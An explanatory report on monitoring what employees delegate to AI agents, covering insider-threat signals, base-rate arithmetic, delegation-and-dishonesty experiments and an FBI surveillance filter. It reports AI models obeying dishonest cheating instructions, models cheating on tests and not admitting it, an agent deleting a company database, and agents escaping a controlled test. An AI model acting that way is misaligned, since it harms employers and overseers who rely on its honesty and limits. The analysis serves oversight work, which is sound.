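# Monitoring what people delegate to AI agents for attempts to avoid oversight

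## How delegation changes what a monitor can see

Insider misuse is the harmful use of access by someone who legitimately holds it, such as a salesperson who copies the customer list before joining a rival, or a clerk who looks up a neighbour's medical records. Passwords do little to stop people who already have access, so organisations with sensitive data watch what their own staff do with it, and governments require some of them to. In the United States, Executive Order 13587 obliges federal departments with access to classified information to run programmes that detect and prevent insider threats. The *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) from the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) explains how to meet the twenty-six minimum standards that accompany the order. Contractors with security clearances have a similar duty, and the *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) from the Defense Counterintelligence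 and Security Agency (DCSA) reminds them that their programmes must gather, integrate and report signs of a possible threat.

These programmes were developed to monitor people who did their own searching, reading and copying. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out steps with software tools to complete a task. The person it acts for is its principal, and delegation means that the principal gives it a task and the authority to carry it out. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists browsing, opening messages, downloading files and submitting credentials among the actions that agents now perform in place of people. It also describes a move from monitoring users to monitoring the person and the agent jointly, with some loss of privacy and some added overhead. Most delegation is ordinary office work, which whoever runs the monitoring may find difficult to distinguish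 from misuse, including when someone delegates a task because doing it by hand would attract notice.

### How organisations watch for misuse

The oldest tool is the audit log, a stored record of who did what to which file or system, and when. An entry might show that M. Okafor's account opened contract 0117 at 10:42 on 3 March. Logs are most useful after the fact. If contract 0117 turns up at a competitor, investigators can list everyone who opened it that month. The federal guide refers agencies to a standard for "user-attributable" logs, which tie each event to a named user, and to a separate directive that requires user activity monitoring on all national security systems.

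The same records can be used to build a behavioural baseline, a statistical picture of what a user normally does, so that software can flag unusual activity. If a payroll clerk who opens about thirty files a day opens six hundred on a Sunday, the software raises an alert. This method had problems well before agents arrived. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026), a review of security techniques that have proved too laborious to use fully, gives several reasons. People's normal behaviour drifts, so analysts must keep retuning the models. A model trained on one company's staff rarely works for another's. To tell a malicious act from a legitimate but unusual one, somebody has to consider the user's role, the current task, the data and the wider business. As a result, both rule-based systems and learned models produce far more false positives than analysts can review.

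Data loss prevention software inspects the content of data in transit, such as email attachments and uploads, and blocks or reports what policy forbids. It looks for recognisable formats such as card numbers, labels such as "confidential", or passages that match documents the company has registered as sensitive. If an employee emails a spreadsheet of customers' card numbers to a private address, the software will probably block the message.

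This monitoring relies on five kinds of evidence: who acted, how much they accessed, when and how fast they did it, what left the organisation, and why they acted. Delegation changes all five, as the following example illustrates.

### Two analysts, one request

Two analysts work in the same sales department, with the same job title, permissions and AI agent. On the same morning, each asks the agent to find and summarise 400 customer contracts and save the result. The first is preparing renewals her manager assigned. The second has secretly accepted a job with a competitor and wants the prices and expiry dates.

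Suppose reading one contract by hand takes three minutes. The whole job then takes twenty hours, and either analyst would leave a record of 400 file openings spread over several days. With the agent, each of them types a sentence and has the summary within the hour.

### What becomes of the five signals

The name beside each opening in the log may well be the analyst's own. Agents commonly log in and act with the permissions of the person they work for, as Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* describes, and the entry then may not show that software did the reading. In other set-ups the agent has its own account, so the log names the agent and may leave out the analyst. Both kinds of entry are accurate but incomplete. Recording both names would help, but one analyst can have several tasks running through one agent at the same time. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability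 for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that ordinary logs cannot in general show which of those tasks an action belonged to.

An agent that uses an employee's credentials can keep acting under that person's name after they leave. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* reports an example that Rob Juncker, chief product officer of the security firm Mimecast, gave at the RSAC 2026 conference. An employee built an agent to gather research data and gave it their own credentials. The agent crawled the organisation's entire OneDrive, Microsoft's file store, and copied the data to a cloud storage account. When the employee left the company, nobody disabled their user account, and the agent kept running under their name. The story comes from a vendor and names no company, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often such things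 happen.

The amount of data someone touched used to be a rough measure of effort. Opening 400 contracts by hand takes persistence, so an investigator could draw some inference from the count. With an agent, it takes one sentence, and both analysts show the same jump over their own past behaviour. If their colleagues start delegating in the same way, the baseline will rise until 400 files in an hour looks normal for the department. The count is also noisier than it was. Mishra and Sharad point out that an agent may follow different sequences of tools on different runs of the same request, backtrack after failures and start sub-agents. The first analyst could repeat her request word for word next week and touch a quite different number of files. Delegation can also lower the count, because an agent that queries a ready-made index may leave one search in the log where a person would have left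 hundreds of file openings.

Delegation makes speed and timing harder to interpret. Reading faster than any human could was once a sign of a script or a stolen account, and activity at two in the morning was a sign of someone avoiding colleagues. Now agents read that fast all day, and people schedule them overnight for convenience. Speed still distinguishes software from people. Security tools caught the OneDrive agent through a rise in API calls (requests from one program to another) and in tokens (the units of text in which providers measure language model use). Such a rise may be enough to start an inquiry in a company where few people use agents, but where hundreds do, it picks out hundreds of people, including both of our analysts.

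Data loss prevention software faces a different problem, because the agent writes new text. A contract might say that the customer "shall receive a reduction of eighteen per cent against list price until the thirty-first of March", while the summary says "18% off, ends March". Four hundred lines like this contain most of what a competitor would want to know, but there may be no line that matches a passage in any of the 400 documents. The new file may also lack the originals' "confidential" label, unless the company's systems copy it over. When the agent saves the summary to a company folder, nothing has left the company, so the software raises no alert for either analyst.

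If the agent's model runs on an outside provider's servers, the text of the contracts left the company as soon as the agent read it. The same is true for both analysts and for a great deal of routine work. According to a Harmonic Security report cited by TechTarget, 4.37% of prompts and 22% of files that employees upload to generative AI tools contain confidential company information. These transfers are a real exposure, but they are so common that they are only weak evidence of one person's intentions.

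The remaining signal is the reason for the act, which no monitoring system ever recorded. Investigators inferred it from the other four signals and from context, often relying on the fact that a person had chosen each step. Someone who opens the merger folder by hand chose to open it, but if an agent opens it halfway through a contract search, the choice may have been the agent's, and the principal may not know it happened. Delegation does leave better evidence than manual work in one respect, because the principal has to put the request into words and many systems keep those requests. An instruction to collect everything useful to a named competitor would establish the motive. Our second analyst gave no such instruction, and her request is the same as her colleague's.

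Help Net Security's *AI adoption brings new security headaches for already stretched CISOs* (2026) reports on a survey by the security vendor Proofpoint. According to the article, security teams have a clear view of how many data stores and generative AI tools are in use, but find it harder to turn that knowledge into controls that account for the user's intent, the sensitivity of the data and how information moves between systems.

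### Three situations behind the same entries

In legitimate delegation, as in the first analyst's case, the purpose is assigned and the task stays within it. In careless delegation, the purpose is also innocent, but the principal grants too much access or too little supervision, and the agent reads, moves or destroys things the task did not call for. In delegation meant to avoid scrutiny, the principal has a harmful purpose and uses the agent to keep the work from being noticed or traced to them.

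As Juncker tells it, the OneDrive case was careless delegation, but the log entries look much like a thief's. An employee's account copied an entire file store to outside storage shortly before the employee left. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a destructive case at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. An agent there ran into mismatched credentials during routine work and deleted the company's entire production database, including backups. A saboteur on the staff could have left much the same record. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without user confirmation.

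The second analyst's purpose is harmful, so this is insider misuse, but it is unclear whether she meant to avoid scrutiny. She may have used the agent to keep 400 file openings out of her own activity record for the week, or she may have used it because she uses it for everything. The employer loses the same information either way and cannot tell from an audit log which reason applied. Her reason matters mainly afterwards, when an investigator may need evidence of deliberate concealment.

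An outsider can leave the same entries by stealing credentials or by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a document or email that an agent reads. In those cases the principal is a victim. Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the identity-security firm SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account.

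The differences between the two analysts are not recorded in the file-access log. The first has an assignment from her manager, perhaps in a planning tool or an email. The second will resign in a fortnight. Her summary may later be moved to a private account, which a monitor could catch as a new event. The federal guide already treats combining information from different sources as the final function of an insider-threat programme, and it calls for human resources, legal counsel and security staff to be in the group that designs one.

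Resignation records are the obvious data to combine with records of delegated tasks. In the Proofpoint survey, among organisations that had suffered a material loss of data, 93% of security leaders said that departing employees had played a role. That figure does not measure the share of departing employees who take data, so an employer who reviewed every resigning employee's delegated tasks could easily find that nearly all were innocent. Resignation records also cannot help a monitor before an employee gives notice.

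### The arithmetic of rare events

Even if a company could combine all this evidence into one good monitor, it would still face the problem that misuse is rare. Mika Aalto, chief executive of the security-training firm Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that insider threats are "needles in boxes of needles", because the people being monitored are authorised users doing their jobs. The following numbers are hypothetical.

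Staff delegate 50,000 tasks to agents each day, of which 5 are misuse. The monitor detects 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate tasks (its false-alarm rate). On average, it flags 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 cases of misuse and 0.01 × 49,995, or about 500, legitimate tasks a day, so fewer than one in a hundred alerts is for actual misuse.

In general, if *N* is the number of tasks, *m* the number that are misuse, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

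share of alerts that are true = *dm* / (*dm* + *f*(*N* − *m*)).

For half the alerts to be true, the two terms at the bottom must be equal. That gives *f* = 4.5 / 49,995, or about 0.009%, which is one false alarm in roughly 11,000 legitimate tasks. This rate is more than a hundred times lower than that of the monitor we started with.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
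| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 500 | 4.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 4.5 | 47% |
| 0.009% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% |

Better detection would hardly help, because a monitor that caught every case of misuse but kept the 1% false-alarm rate would still produce 5 true alerts among 500 false ones. The 1% monitor is still of some use, since a task it flags is about ninety times as likely to be misuse as one picked at random. But investigating its alerts would take a lot of work. If an analyst needs fifteen minutes per alert, 504 alerts would take 126 hours, or about sixteen people working full time, and they would spend nearly all of it questioning colleagues who had done nothing wrong. These alerts would also join an already long queue. Ciocarlie and colleagues note that even modest-sized organisations generate tens of thousands of security alerts a week.

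If a second check on the flagged tasks performed as well as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 4 true alerts and 5 false ones would remain. But that independence is doubtful if both checks use similar evidence. A legitimate task that looks odd by volume will usually look odd by speed too, because the same agent produced both. A check that uses a different sort of evidence, such as whether a manager assigned the work, is more likely to make independent mistakes.

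The calculation also doesn't apply to the two analysts, because it assumes that misuse and legitimate work leave different traces on average, and their tasks leave the same traces. Any rule that relies only on the log of their tasks will flag both or neither, whatever its threshold. If forty tasks a day look like theirs and one of them is misuse, the company can either investigate all forty people, thirty-nine of them innocent, or miss the guilty one.

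### How common the problem is

Everything above depends on an invented figure of five misuses a day. The available surveys don't provide a real one because they count companies and incidents, and the calculation requires a count of tasks.

The most recent study is one that Trellix published in October 2026, which Khaleej Times' *UAE firms lose $2.88m a year to insider security incidents* (2026) calls *Mind of the CISO: The New Insider*. Trellix sells security products, so it has an interest in the answer. Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic newspaper report *دراسة جديدة* adds that Trellix commissioned an independent research agency, which questioned 600 chief information security officers or senior security officials in August and September.

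Help Net Security reports that 95% of the companies surveyed had at least one insider incident in the previous year with some link to an AI agent or similar autonomous software, counting any linked incident, however minor. In the same survey, 587 of the 600 companies (98%) reported an insider incident of some kind. When almost every company has had an incident and almost every company uses AI, the 95% headline figure is not very informative.

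On average, the survey's respondents attributed 43% of incidents to accidental or careless acts by employees and other trusted users, 29% to deliberate abuse by the same people, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems. Even by this count, people account for most incidents. But the categories do not fit delegation well, because an agent that copies a file store acts for someone. The 28% may include incidents caused by careless principals, by malicious ones, and by agents that went astray on their own. It is unclear how many of those incidents resemble the second analyst's. Help Net Security mentions two serious cases: an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by agents that had escaped a controlled test. On the facts given, neither resembles hers.

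Of the respondents, 63% said they lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools, and 79% said AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. They said it takes about seven hours to detect an incident and another eight to respond. Either analyst's agent would have finished its task long before then. The barrier to detection they named most often, at 46%, was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring.

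In June 2026 the Behavioral Threat Analysis Center of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency issued a bulletin on the same subject. *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, a FedScoop opinion piece by an executive of the security vendor Illumio, reports the bulletin's finding that 44% of organisations surveyed had little or no visibility into what AI agents were doing. It also reports a warning that "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without the employer's approval, can create new ways for data to be exposed.

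The 44% is uncertain. It appears to come from research by DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, but DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* says that "nearly half" of organisations report minimal or no visibility. DTEX's own summary and Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* both give 44% as the share who believe that malicious use of agents will increase the risk of data theft. The two percentages may be the same by coincidence, or somebody may have copied the wrong one. The practical meaning is much the same either way, since 44% is close to "nearly half".

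The two vendors' surveys differ more on whether an agent is an insider. In Trellix's, 78% of respondents include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. In DTEX's, only 19% of organisations classify agents as equivalent to human insiders, and 18% have fully integrated AI governance into their insider-risk programmes. The surveys' questions differ, and a company can easily list agents as a risk without having worked out how to monitor them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026, for the first time since 2020. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide* reports that the new material on AI deals with its use to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld notes that the guide does not cover the risk from agents that work inside an organisation with an employee's authority.

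## Experiments on whether people cheat more when they delegate to AI

The calculations about rare events assumed that delegation doesn't change the number of misuses, but it might. Someone who would never falsify an expense claim might let software do it, and a monitor would then have more cases to find and less evidence to find them with. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments where people could earn money by having a machine lie for them. The experiments started from the idea that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, or having others see them that way, and will give up some money to avoid it. Delegation might weaken this reluctance if it lets a person get the lie without spelling it out.

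### The die-roll task

In the die-roll task, a participant sees a die roll, reports the number and earns that many US cents, with no penalty for a false report. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which totalled 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Behavioural scientists have used the task in hundreds of studies, and earlier research linked cheating in it to fare-dodging, school misconduct and deceptive selling.

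The first experiment had 597 participants in the United States, whom the researchers recruited online and divided at random into four groups. One group reported its own rolls. The other three had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and each group instructed it differently:

- With explicit rules, the participant stated what the machine should report for each possible roll, so a cheat had to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6".
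- With example data, the participant trained the machine on one of three sets of past reports, which were truthful, sometimes inflated, or always six.
- With a general goal, the participant set a seven-position dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

In a second experiment, with 801 people, those in the delegating groups could choose between using the machine and reporting for themselves. The table includes only the people who chose the machine and the group that was not given this choice.

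| Who reported, and on what instruction | People, first experiment | People, second experiment | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| Machine, explicit rules | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| Machine, example data | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| Machine, general goal | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

The researchers had expected more people to delegate under the vaguer methods, but about half delegated under every method. Those who chose to delegate were also about as honest as those who had to. If delegation had mainly attracted people who intended to cheat, those who chose it should have cheated more. In this task, then, choosing to delegate was not a sign that someone intended to cheat.

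### Written instructions, and who obeys them

The next 390 participants gave written instructions, which is also how most office agents take requests. Each participant wrote one instruction for a human and one for a chatbot, then stated what reports they had wanted. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as with explicit rules. Participants did not ask for noticeably more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

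The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to carry out, and GPT-4 followed the dishonest ones more often. The human agents earned up to 50 cents for matching what the instructions' author wanted, so refusing cost them money. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, humans and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the instructions were fully dishonest, such as "please cheat for the maximum", 42% of the humans complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other.

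The die-roll task has no obvious victim, so Köbis and colleagues also ran a tax version. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26% of the fully dishonest instructions and GPT-4 with 61%. This time, people did want slightly more cheating from a machine agent, asking it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for a human agent. That comparison includes only 695 of the 993 people recruited, because the researchers removed suspected bots and a larger number of people whose instructions made no sense.

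An employee who asks a colleague to falsify records may well be refused, and the colleague becomes a potential witness. The organisation loses both safeguards when the employee delegates to an AI agent that complies. However, the researchers point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

### Warnings, and how newer models behave

The researchers then tried to make the models refuse. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. When given no warning, Llama complied with 79% of the fully dishonest die-roll instructions and the other three with 98%. The researchers wrote three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls. They placed each warning either in the system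 prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or at the end of the user's request.

GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat under all six combinations. The three newer models mostly kept cheating under five of them, and only the prohibition at the end of the request changed their usual response. In the tax task, the models were more cautious to begin with, and that prohibition again worked best.

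A dishonest user is unlikely to add such a sentence, but an employer's software could append it to every request, as the researchers did. However, the sentence has to name the particular lie, and no employer can write one for every task. It also wouldn't stop the second of our two analysts, because the company wants its staff to summarise contracts. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) had a similar weakness. They refused requests from strangers that looked overtly suspicious but complied with most others, including one that led to the disclosure of 124 email records.

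The researchers tested the warnings on the four models in January 2025, and the models' makers have since replaced them several times. There seems to be no published replication with newer models. The closest evidence is about whether agents cheat on their own initiative, not whether they obey a dishonest principal. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026) put agents from seven models into teams with a peer that cheated, behaved honestly or kept silent. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol always did, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did in at least 98% of cases. The other three models cheated in 45% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the peer.

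A model that never cheats unprompted might still cheat when asked. But current models differ so much that it would be unwise to apply the 2025 figure of 93%, or any other single figure, to AI agents in general, and an employer would have to test the model it uses.

Warnings had a less certain effect in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), where models faced coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. A cautionary cue cut the odds of cheating by about 40%, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Pressure raised the odds by about 76%. The cue's uncertain effect doesn't conflict with the die-roll result, because the warning that worked there was an explicit prohibition.

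### Does vagueness explain the cheating?

Köbis and colleagues attribute their results to deniability. A participant who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" knows they are writing a lie. One who turns a dial towards profit earns the same money but can think of the lie as the machine's idea. Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist not involved in the research, similarly argues in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* that lying hurts people's self-image, but may hurt it less when they only nudge someone else towards the lie.

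Genuine ignorance is a less likely explanation. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine trained on each dataset would do, the most common answer was correct for all of them. So most people who picked the "always six" data probably knew what the machine would do.

The first experiment assigned people to groups at random, which makes it unlikely that the goal-setters were less honest to begin with. Vague instructions also didn't pay more, since the maximum was 60 cents whatever the method. In an office, though, incentives may still matter. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper, holds people's preferences fixed and examines how AI changes the actions open to them and the payoffs of those actions. Copying the contents of 400 contracts by hand takes twenty hours, and an agent removes that work even if the person's conscience hasn't changed.

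Deniability does not explain all of the results, though. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% even under explicit rules, which leave nothing vague, and the researchers had not expected this. That is a quarter of the whole drop from 95% to 15%, so handing over the task seems to matter in itself. Written instructions are a bigger problem for the theory. They can be as vague as the writer likes, and one participant told the machine to do what it thought right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". If vagueness frees people to cheat, written instructions should have produced results closer to the dial's, yet only about 25% asked for cheating. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral feelings, and found no clear pattern.

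The 15% figure for the dial also needs some care, because only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so about 14% of people setting it at random would have counted as honest. Participants were not all choosing at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of those who cheated chose maximum profit. That is at least 28% of all participants, twice what chance would give. But someone who chose a middle position may have been looking for a reasonable compromise between two goals the researchers had offered, and may not have thought of it as lying.

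The dial and the datasets also presented cheating as an option, which participants could take as permission. Participants who wrote explicit rules had to think of the lie themselves. However, the 390 participants watched videos of the machine obeying dishonest requests before they wrote their instructions, and most still asked for honesty, which counts against this reading. An experiment that offered ready-made explicit rules, including "always report six", would help to separate the effect of permission from the effect of vagueness.

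Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) found this in a game where a group loses out if its members contribute too little. The die-roll experiments support only the narrower conclusion that many more people will choose a profitable lie when they can select it than when they have to write it out. Deniability is a plausible reason, but this has not yet been established.

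### From die rolls to customer contracts

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls. They were anonymous to each other and had no job to lose. Real stakes could make cheating more or less common, because an employee could gain much more, such as a job offer from a competitor, but could also be fired. The research linking the task to behavior such as fare-dodging is about people who report their own rolls, so it is unclear whether the delegated version predicts behavior outside the laboratory.

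More importantly, the experiments are about lying, and each lie could be checked against a true number. The second analyst doesn't have to lie to her agent, because her request accurately describes what she wants. The experiments give some reason to expect that delegation will increase misuse, but we can't tell from them whether five cases a day would become six or fifty.

### What an instruction can tell a monitor

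Some written instructions make the motive clear. One participant in the tax task wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Lawyers have started to ask for chat records for this reason.

Vague instructions are much harder to interpret, even for people who know the circumstances. Independent raters classed 40% of the die-roll instructions as requests for cheating, compared with 25% for the people who wrote them and 26% for GPT-4. Most of the disagreement was over partial cheating, which the raters saw in 25% of the instructions and the writers in 10%. The raters knew the task and knew that a false report would pay. A security analyst who reads "pull together anything useful on these accounts" may not know what the job was or who stood to gain.

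Vague requests are also normal in an office, because much of the point of an agent is not having to specify every step. Suppose that 80% of harmful tasks and 60% of legitimate ones begin with a vague instruction (both figures are invented). Of the 50,000 daily tasks in the earlier example, 4 harmful tasks and about 30,000 legitimate ones would then begin with one. Learning that an instruction was vague would raise the estimated chance of misuse from one in 10,000 to one in 7,500, which is still too low to justify questioning anybody. Learning that it was precise and innocent-looking would halve the chance, to about one in 20,000, but would not rule out misuse.

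A bad outcome does not show what a person meant by a vague instruction either, because the agent may have broken the rules on its own. Britain's AI Security Institute ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic through cybersecurity tests with clear rules. All five tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

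Questioning the agent afterwards may not help much. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. In the coding tasks, models clearly explained the problem to the user in only 27% of the episodes where they cheated.

The person's account can be unreliable too, even when nobody has done anything wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts analyse data with an agent that was randomly set to favour one of two defensible choices. The experts went with the choice the agent favoured on 86% of the analytical decisions, but only 15% of them mentioned the agent when they explained their choices afterwards. An employee who sincerely explains why a task was done a certain way may be describing a choice the agent made.

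Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let principals easily claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions. When someone requests bulk access to files, an employer might have the agent ask what the work is for before it starts. The first analyst would answer "renewals", and her manager could confirm it. The second would have to admit her purpose or write a false one, which the company could check against the work it assigned. The experiments suggest that having to write the lie would deter some people, though nobody has tested this with employees and company data.

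## The FBI filter that searched without being counted as a search

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has to state a purpose before it runs a bulk search of one store of data, and an employer could apply the same rule to its staff. Until March 2025, the FBI also had a tool that ran such searches without asking for a purpose or keeping the record that auditors need. The tool was a filter with a drop-down menu that people operated by hand, not an AI agent. But it is a documented case of software running searches without recording them, even though the oversight rules covered those searches. Officials and a court had to decide what counts as a search when software does part of the work.

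### What a query is, and who checks it

The data come from surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Agencies may not target Americans under it, but when a foreign target emails someone in Ohio, the email goes into the database, and the FBI can later search it for that person. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules for collecting and searching the data each year.

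The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) sets out those rules. A query is the use of one or more terms to retrieve raw Section 702 data, including metadata such as who wrote to whom. It is a "U.S. person query" if a term, such as a phone number or an email address, is reasonably likely to identify a specific US person. US persons include citizens, green-card holders and American companies. Anyone running a query must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to retrieve little else.

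FBI staff face further checks on U.S. person queries. Congress wrote these into law in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, though the FBI had already adopted several of them:

- Before the search, the employee writes down the facts that justify it.
- A supervisor or an FBI attorney approves it, except in emergencies. Searches about politicians or journalists need the Deputy Director's approval.
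- An attorney approves every batch job, in which one action runs many terms under one justification, such as all the numbers in a captured phone.
- After the search, FBI auditors review it, and Justice Department lawyers audit it again within 180 days.

A batch job is the closest example of delegation in this case, since one instruction can start fifty searches. If two of the fifty phone numbers fail the standard, all fifty queries count as non-compliant. Justice Department reviewers found tens of thousands of non-compliant batch queries from 2019 to 2021, but only a few after September 2023, when the FBI began to require an attorney's approval for every batch. So the rules could work for software that searched in bulk, provided it recorded each search term.

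*Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019) recounts how the FBI proposed in 2018 to keep that record by logging all its queries together, without marking which ones concerned Americans. The FBI argued that staff would otherwise have to research each term first, which would take time from investigations and discourage searches. The court replied that such a log would defeat the purpose of the record, and an appeals court agreed in 2019.

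### The counts, and what moved them

The FBI's reported totals have fallen by more than 99% since 2021, but the FBI changed its counting method in that time. It used to count every search and now counts each search term once. The Record reported that running the same query several times adds only one to the total.

| Year | Every search | Each term once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | |
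| 2022 | about 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | | 57,094 |
| 2024 | | 5,518 |
| 2025 | | 7,413 |

The two figures for 2022 suggest that the new method lowers the total by about 40% even if FBI staff do nothing differently.

A software change had a larger effect. FBI staff often search several databases at once through a single system. Until the summer of 2021, that system included Section 702 data by default, and staff had to opt out if their search did not meet the standard. Many forgot and searched intercepted communications by accident. The FBI then required staff to opt in instead. U.S. person queries fell by 93%, from 3,171,012 in the first half of the year to 223,041 in the second.

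The new default explains only part of the drop. According to the Oversight Board's staff, almost all of the first-half total came from several large batch jobs that one employee ran to find potential victims of a Russian cyber threat. The FBI had also begun to require an attorney's approval for batches of 100 terms or more. A total in the millions therefore came mostly from one person using a bulk tool, much as 400 file openings in an hour can come from one sentence typed to an agent.

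The 90% fall from 2023 to 2024 is harder to explain. Justice Department officials suggested that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline had discouraged people from searching. They also had anecdotal evidence that some staff were reading the data by hand instead of running queries. The board's staff treat this mainly as a waste of time, but it also makes the count less informative. Someone who reads a foreign target's messages one by one may learn as much about an American as someone who searches for her, but the reading isn't counted.

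### How the filter worked

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which the government released with redactions, gives the best public description of the filter. The filter was part of an FBI system that holds raw surveillance data. To review communications with a target, a user first chose a case file or targeted account from a menu or search bar. The user could then open a list of "participants", the people who had been in contact with the target, and choose one to see only that person's messages. The list also showed how many times each participant appeared.

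Suppose a foreign target exchanged 2,000 messages with 80 people, including 25 messages with a teacher in Ohio. An FBI employee who types the teacher's email address into a search box is running a U.S. person query, which requires a written reason and an approval. An employee who instead opens the target's account and picks the teacher from the menu gets the same 25 messages without needing a written reason or an approval.

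The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* explains that the FBI did not at first regard this narrowing as a separate query. That view has some logic, because the employee was already entitled to see all 2,000 messages returned by the search for the foreign target, and the filter only hid 1,975 of them.

The Justice Department's National Security Division learned of the filter in August 2024, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. The court ordered the division to find out whether the filter ran queries, and in February 2025 the division reported that it did. When a user chose a participant, the system searched the raw data again using that participant's account as the search term, rather than just sorting the earlier results. The FBI switched the filter off and promised to notify the court if it decided to turn the filter back on.

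Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026), a Romanian report that draws on Wired, dates the shutdown to March 2025 and says the FBI later restored the tool after changes that the Justice Department had approved. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, the FBI now records and restricts each use as if it were several separate queries.

The division's finding depended on how programmers had built the filter. If it had hidden rows on the user's screen without searching the database again, the same reasoning might have led to the opposite answer, even though the employee would still have ended up with the teacher's 25 messages.

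### Why nobody could audit its past use

For an ordinary query, auditors can look up the search term, the label showing whether it refers to an American, the written reason and the approval. The FBI did not treat filter searches as queries, so it collected none of this for them. The National Security Division told the court that it lacked the historical data to determine whether the searches had complied with the rules, and that it was still working with the FBI to find out what records of the tool's use might exist.

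Even a complete log of clicks would only partly solve this. It might show when an employee selected the teacher, and an auditor could then check whether she is American. But the query standard depends on what the employee was looking for and what facts he had at the time. If he never wrote those down, the auditor would have to rely on the employee's memory, or on a justification he wrote once he knew someone was checking.

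The same court opinion describes a second tool that confused the records. One FBI system automatically marked stored items, including messages that appeared to be empty, though some of these may have contained data. The FBI generally has to delete unreviewed data after five years, but its deletion software could treat any mark as a sign that somebody had reviewed the item, and keep it for longer. The FBI switched off the empty-message marking in October 2024, but it cannot tell which existing marks came from software and which from people, so it does not know how much it wrongly kept. The court thought the harm was probably small. An audit log that lists an agent's file openings under the analyst's name has the same fault, because it also records software's actions as a person's.

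### What a compliance rate of 98.5% covers

The filter's defenders and critics mostly agree on these facts but disagree about what they mean for the FBI's record. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff, 98.5% of U.S. person queries complied with the rules between April and November 2024, the first months under the new law, and 98.66% did over the full year to April 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reported a rate of 98.9% in *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The board's staff judge that the filter probably posed a minimal risk to privacy, because its results would nearly always have overlapped with those of the preceding search. On this reading, government lawyers corrected a mistaken interpretation, and the reforms are working.

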